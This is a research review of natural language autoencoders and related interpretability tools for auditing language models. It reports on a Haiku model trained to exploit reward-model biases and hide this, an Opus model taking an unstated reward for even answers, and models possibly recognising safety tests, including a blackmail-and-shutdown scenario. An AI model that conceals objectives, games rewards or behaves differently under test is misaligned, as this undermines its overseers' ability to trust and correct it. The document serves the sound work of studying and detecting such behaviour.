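Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs in a full audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted objective. Its training included invented documents about a University of Oxford study of reward models, the models that score answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases in these models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught Haiku to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal this.

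The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it succeeded if it discovered that Haiku knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Agents with an NLA succeeded without access to Haiku's training data, while a sparse autoencoder trained on the same general texts didn't help. In a typical success, the agent got Haiku to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that linked this to known biases in reward models. Some descriptions named the Oxford study, which wasn't in any of the texts used to train the NLA.

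However, the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered Haiku, so its own weights contained what Haiku had learned from the invented documents. It may have found the idea of reward-model bias in the activation, or found only a recipe with chocolate and supplied the study from its own weights, like the verbalizer that recovers a sum from an activation and then solves it itself.

For some purposes, this doesn't matter. The verbalizer could only have learned about the study from Haiku's weights, so a description that names the study shows that Haiku had learned about it. An auditor looking for a hidden objective would want to know this. But the description wouldn't show that Haiku's activations represented the study when it added the chocolate.

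An experiment with an oracle made from Qwen3 shows that this is a practical concern. Qwen3 tends to withhold facts about subjects that are censored in China. When the experimenters asked the oracle about two of these subjects, it sometimes revealed more with no activations than with activations from Qwen3. The extra training that turned Qwen3 into an oracle had apparently weakened its tendency to withhold these facts.

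Some evidence suggests that Haiku's verbalizer did read the idea from the activations. The idea appeared in descriptions from a layer just before the middle of the network, but descriptions from a later layer mentioned only individual biases. Other researchers had found a feature for reward-model bias at the earlier layer but not at the later one. If the verbalizer's own memory were enough to produce the idea, we would expect it to appear in descriptions from the later layer too. The comparison is imperfect because the NLAs for the two layers were trained separately and may have learned to report different things.

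Swapping the models would be a better test. If this verbalizer still brought up the Oxford study when describing activations from an unaltered Haiku 3.5, it would be relying on its own memory. A verbalizer made from the unaltered Haiku could also describe the altered model's activations, as in the tests with secret words. It would be unlikely to name a study missing from its training data, but if it mentioned biases in reward models only for the altered Haiku, that information must have come from the activations.

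## Whether a description says what an internal state does

Even a description that comes from the activation can be wrong about the activation's role. A verbalizer might correctly detect apologetic words in an activation, but wrongly add that the model is using them to soften bad news. Šekrst and Geld argue that a reconstruction score can't detect this mistake, because rebuilding a state requires identifying it but not explaining what it does.

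### Identifying a state and explaining it

Their argument has five steps:

1. An explanation of a state is faithful only if the role it gives the state is the role the state plays in producing the output.
2. To rebuild a state, the reconstructor needs only a description that picks it out from other states.
3. A description can pick out a state while giving a false account of its role, or none at all.
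4. The score measures only the distance between the original and rebuilt activations.
5. A good score therefore doesn't confirm what the description claims about the state's role.

Šekrst and Geld imagine an internal state that fires on words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately". Its description lists those words and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. In the simplest case, the reconstructor needs only the list of words, so the score would stay the same if the remark about bad news were deleted or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class.

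In practice, either remark would probably shift the reconstruction a little, and could improve the score whether or not it was true. An intervention that suppresses the state could distinguish between them. The model should become blunter if the state softens bad news, and should treat different readers more alike if the state estimates social class.

True descriptions can also differ in how much they explain. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first reflects how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. A real activation contains more than the idea of Texas, so the two phrases would give somewhat different reconstructions. Šekrst and Geld ask the reader to imagine a reconstructor that recovers only what the phrases have in common, in which case both would get the same score.

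They connect this with the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, the way it presents that thing. The two phrases have the same reference but different senses. Saul Kripke added that a description can fix a word's reference without giving its meaning. The length of a stick in Paris once fixed what "one metre" referred to, but this didn't explain what a metre is. In the same way, a description can pick out an activation without explaining what that activation does.

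The third step is the most open to challenge, because what identifies a state may also be part of its role. If an activation contains a plan to end a line of verse with "rabbit", the word "rabbit" both identifies the activation and indicates what the model will write. The description "the model is thinking about rabbits" contains the same word but doesn't mention the plan. The tests that deleted claims from descriptions covered only claims about the input text, so they don't show how much describing a state's role adds to the score.

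### What an intervention can confirm

In the Dallas experiment, replacing the "Texas" feature with one for California changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". This tested the explanation because the model would still have answered "Austin" if the feature had accompanied mentions of Dallas without affecting the answer.

However, the "Texas" feature belonged to a substitute model that researchers had trained to imitate Claude Haiku 3.5 using parts that are easier to interpret. Even if the substitute imitates Haiku well, its parts may not correspond to anything in Haiku.

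Šekrst and Geld think this weakens the experiment but does not invalidate it, because the researchers observed the change in the original model's answer. If the substitute had badly misrepresented Haiku, its predictions about Haiku's answers would tend to be wrong. The larger practical problem is that tracing the features behind an answer takes a lot of human work for each prompt.

Interventions can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns that a large change can put a model into a state it would never reach naturally. A change with no effect doesn't prove that a state is irrelevant, because another part of the model may do the same job. The survey recommends choosing controls to suit the claim. For example, a random change of the same size shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect.

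### Steering with an edited description

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld comes from experiments that use the descriptions themselves to intervene. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and used the difference to steer the model. If R(z) is the activation rebuilt from description z, then

Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)

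new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Here h is the model's activation, ‖h‖ is its length, and α sets the strength of the change. Dividing Δ by its length leaves only its direction, so with α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as the activation. Subtracting one reconstruction from the other also cancels any error they share.

In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It normally ended the next line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the edit to steer the model at the line break. At steering strengths of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about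 half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula, changing "reward" to "penalty", and averaged the resulting vectors from five descriptions. Steering with this average made odd answers more common than steering with a random vector did, and the model still answered only with numbers.

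The word "penalty" doesn't name an odd number, so the vector probably affected something that links the reward to the choice. But the original behaviour was fragile. It depended on the size of the reward and didn't seem to occur in the public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the answer, but not that the experiment confirmed what kind of state it was. The researchers took the result as evidence of the model's belief about what would be rewarded. The state might instead represent the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The added vector might also work like a new instruction that penalises even numbers. These differences may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to know whether information about the reward could affect the answer, but they matter more for claims about what the model believed or intended.

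Steering can also work when the original description is poor. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used edited descriptions to change how a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reasons about maths problems. Vitenko replaced the last paragraph of each description, which predicted what the model would write next, with a fixed sentence that predicted either a doubt, such as "Wait, let me double-check that", or the next step of the solution. The table shows how often the model's next paragraph began with a doubt after a single change at a paragraph break.

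| Vector added | Where the model had originally continued | Where the model had originally written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| From the edit that predicts doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| From the edit that predicts the next step | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Where the model's behaviour had room to change, the edits generally changed it as their wording suggested, and the random vector had little effect. Vitenko kept the vectors weak because stronger ones suppressed doubt even when they came from control edits.

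Yet these descriptions were not very accurate. The NLA's FVE on the model's reasoning was only 0.30, and one published description quotes a sentence the model never wrote. The replacement sentences were also the same for every activation. Vitenko didn't test whether text written by hand, without any description of the activation, would have worked as well. If it had, the result would show that the reconstructor can turn words into effective steering vectors, but not that the verbalizer described the original state correctly.

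Šekrst and Geld propose testing a claim about a state's role by editing the claim and rebuilding the activation from the edited description. If the reconstruction stays the same, the round-trip score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. But a vector produced by editing a claim about penalties might change the model's answers even if the original activation contained nothing about rewards. Making the same edit to the description of an unrelated activation would help rule this out.

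Researchers can also replace the activation with the edited reconstruction instead of adding a vector to it. In the rhyme experiment, replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", with an NLA trained on the layer where earlier work had found the plan for the rhyme. The failure in Opus doesn't refute the description, because the plan may be stronger at another layer or spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction may have left something out.

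### Whether a model suspects a test

Claims about a model's suspicions are harder to check. Researchers want to detect evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, because a model that recognises a safety test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. One test gave Opus 4.6 the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model declined without mentioning a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

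Nobody can observe whether the model had this suspicion, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make it stronger or weaker. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description indicated awareness of a test.

| What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|
| Used conversations from tests or from ordinary use | More than 5% of conversations flagged in 10 of 16 tests, against 4% of ordinary coding conversations |
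| Added or subtracted a direction associated with being tested | Flags rose with addition and fell with subtraction in all six tests |
| Rewrote test prompts to seem more realistic | Flags fell or stayed the same in all eleven tests, though several differences were within the noise |

In seven of the ten tests that exceeded 5%, the model never mentioned suspicion in its output. The researchers concluded that NLAs can detect unspoken awareness, but cautioned that the percentages don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test. On the blackmail test, the descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model's own words did, probably because the 50 tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

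Flagging a conversation based on a single description also makes the measure sensitive to mistakes. If 1% of descriptions wrongly indicated awareness, independently of one another, about 40% of conversations would be flagged. Only 4% of coding conversations were flagged, so such mistakes are much rarer there. They could still be more common on exam questions, where a description of the format can resemble a description of a test.

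Šekrst and Geld argue that all three results show only that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. The state might track artificial-looking prompts or the format of standard test questions, and the verbalizer might then describe it as suspicion. The rewritten prompts don't rule this out, because rewriting a prompt can remove its textbook style along with the reason to suspect a test. For example, one chemistry question began "You have prepared an unknown organic compound", and its rewritten version began "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab".

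Steering seems better evidence because the prompts stay the same. But the researchers obtained the added direction by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a similar prompt that didn't. The direction may therefore represent the topic of testing, which the verbalizer could report whether or not the model suspected it was being tested.

Some of the flagged descriptions also fit the rival explanation, that the model recognises the format of a test without believing it is being tested. The researchers counted "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a standard set of programming tasks, as awareness of being tested, but not "Indian chemistry exam format".

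Work on probes suggests that format is a serious alternative explanation. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to distinguish standard test questions from ordinary requests. The probe classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were rewritten as structured test questions. Making the requests formal without changing their structure had almost no effect. A probe trained on examples that separated format from purpose misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests, but it may have learned to recognise the datasets the examples came from.

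An earlier study, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), reached a more favourable conclusion. Its probe had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. These controls rule out two simple cues as explanations for the probe's result, but not the structure of a multiple-choice question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, with 16 pairs of prompts matched in task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a test and the other presents it as a real request. The probe might still detect the mention of a test rather than the model's belief that it is being tested.

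Devbunova's result is consistent with models sometimes suspecting a test, because an exam-like format is a good reason to suspect one. To check whether the NLA is responding to suspicion or just to the format, researchers could give the model an innocent reason for the format, such as a company form that turns customers' requests into multiple-choice questions. If the NLA still indicated a test just as often, that would support the view that it was responding to format.

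### Predicting the effect of a change to the prompt

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that for hidden suspicions and objectives, there may be no other check. Testing descriptions on questions with known answers is one way to judge how far to trust them in such cases.

Karvonen and colleagues did this with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which edits prompts to find the causes of odd behaviour. They kept only edits that changed one thing and had reproducible results. They also required a concrete cause, which excluded cases such as a character's name changing after small, unrelated edits.

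For Gemma 3 27B, this left 1,294 claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour. A predictor saw the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. With the NLA, it could also request descriptions up to five times, at up to 32 tokens each time. The researchers tested activation oracles and sparse autoencoders in a similar way. The table gives each predictor's AUC, where guessing would score 0.5.

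| Predictor | Conversation only | With NLA | With oracle | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 | 0.810 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 | 0.784 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, even when Opus 4.8 could make more requests or see more descriptions. The descriptions did change its answers, mostly towards predicting that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't.

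In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would not change Gemma's choice. The descriptions had the right subject, since xqc is a famous streamer, but they suggested the wrong cause for the choice.

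In another case, the descriptions helped the predictor. Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for a chatbot. The proposed edit reminded Gemma that the chatbot had to reply in natural language. None of the descriptions mentioned the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't, so the predictor correctly inferred that the reminder wouldn't help.

Explicit statements of cause were rare, but weaker clues appeared for 47% of the edits that mattered and 30% of those that didn't. Adding these clues to predictions based on the conversation raised the AUC by only 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already available from the conversation.

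Karvonen and colleagues also questioned how much descriptions help suggest hypotheses. They took four behaviours whose causes Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had identified with NLAs, including the unexpected replies in Russian, and told two older Claude models only what the behaviour was. For every behaviour, each model named the cause in its first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The comparison may favour guessing, because the researchers knew the causes when they described the behaviours. Even so, finding a plausible cause may be easier than establishing which one is right.

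### Whether a hint caused the answer

In a narrower causal test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B a series of 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. The NLA described the activation at the final square, and a judge used the description to estimate whether that square had caused Qwen's wrong answer.

The researchers removed the misleading square to test whether it had caused Qwen's error. The square had caused the error if Qwen then answered correctly, but not if Qwen gave the same wrong answer. They repeated each version five times, dropped cases without a consistent answer, and kept 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty.

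Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' earlier test with squares required only a fact about the text, while this one requires information about what Qwen would have done with a different text. The square marks a wrong option in both kinds of case, so reporting that it does can't help the judge. Scores didn't rise with training beyond the first 100 steps or with the improved NLA described earlier.

### Descriptions or activations at fault

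Both sets of results could mean that the activations lack the necessary information, or that the descriptions leave it out. An invented example shows why an activation may not be enough. Suppose two film-review models have the same activation, which contains one number for praise and one for an exclamation mark:

(praise, exclamation mark) = (1, 1)

The first model's later layers use only the number for praise, and the second model's use only the number for the exclamation mark. Both models answer "positive", and a perfect description of the activation would be the same for both. But setting the number for the exclamation mark to zero would change only the second model's answer. The role of each number depends on the later layers, which the activation doesn't contain.

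Karvonen and colleagues raise the possibility that activations are incomplete in this way, and that causal claims require access to a model's weights or the connections among its parts. All three tools in their study failed, which is consistent with this, but the tools could also share a weakness.

Activations can still contain clues about what caused an answer. A given model's later layers stay fixed, so a strong representation of a hint may reliably coincide with a changed answer. This would explain how Denamganaï's probes could detect a hint's influence that the descriptions never mentioned.

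NLA descriptions can also contain information about what a model is about to do. Vitenko found that they included the word "Wait" 43.6% of the time just before Qwen began a paragraph with it, compared with 1.7% before an ordinary paragraph. The word's presence helps predict the next step but doesn't identify what caused the doubt.

Training a probe on the activations from Bazzani and Mossing's test would help locate the fault. If the probe could detect whether the square had caused the error, better descriptions might include this information too. If probes failed at every layer, the information might be missing or too complex for a simple classifier to detect. Karvonen and colleagues suggest training the existing tools on the results of their experiments, which would reward descriptions for identifying causes correctly as well as for rebuilding the activation.
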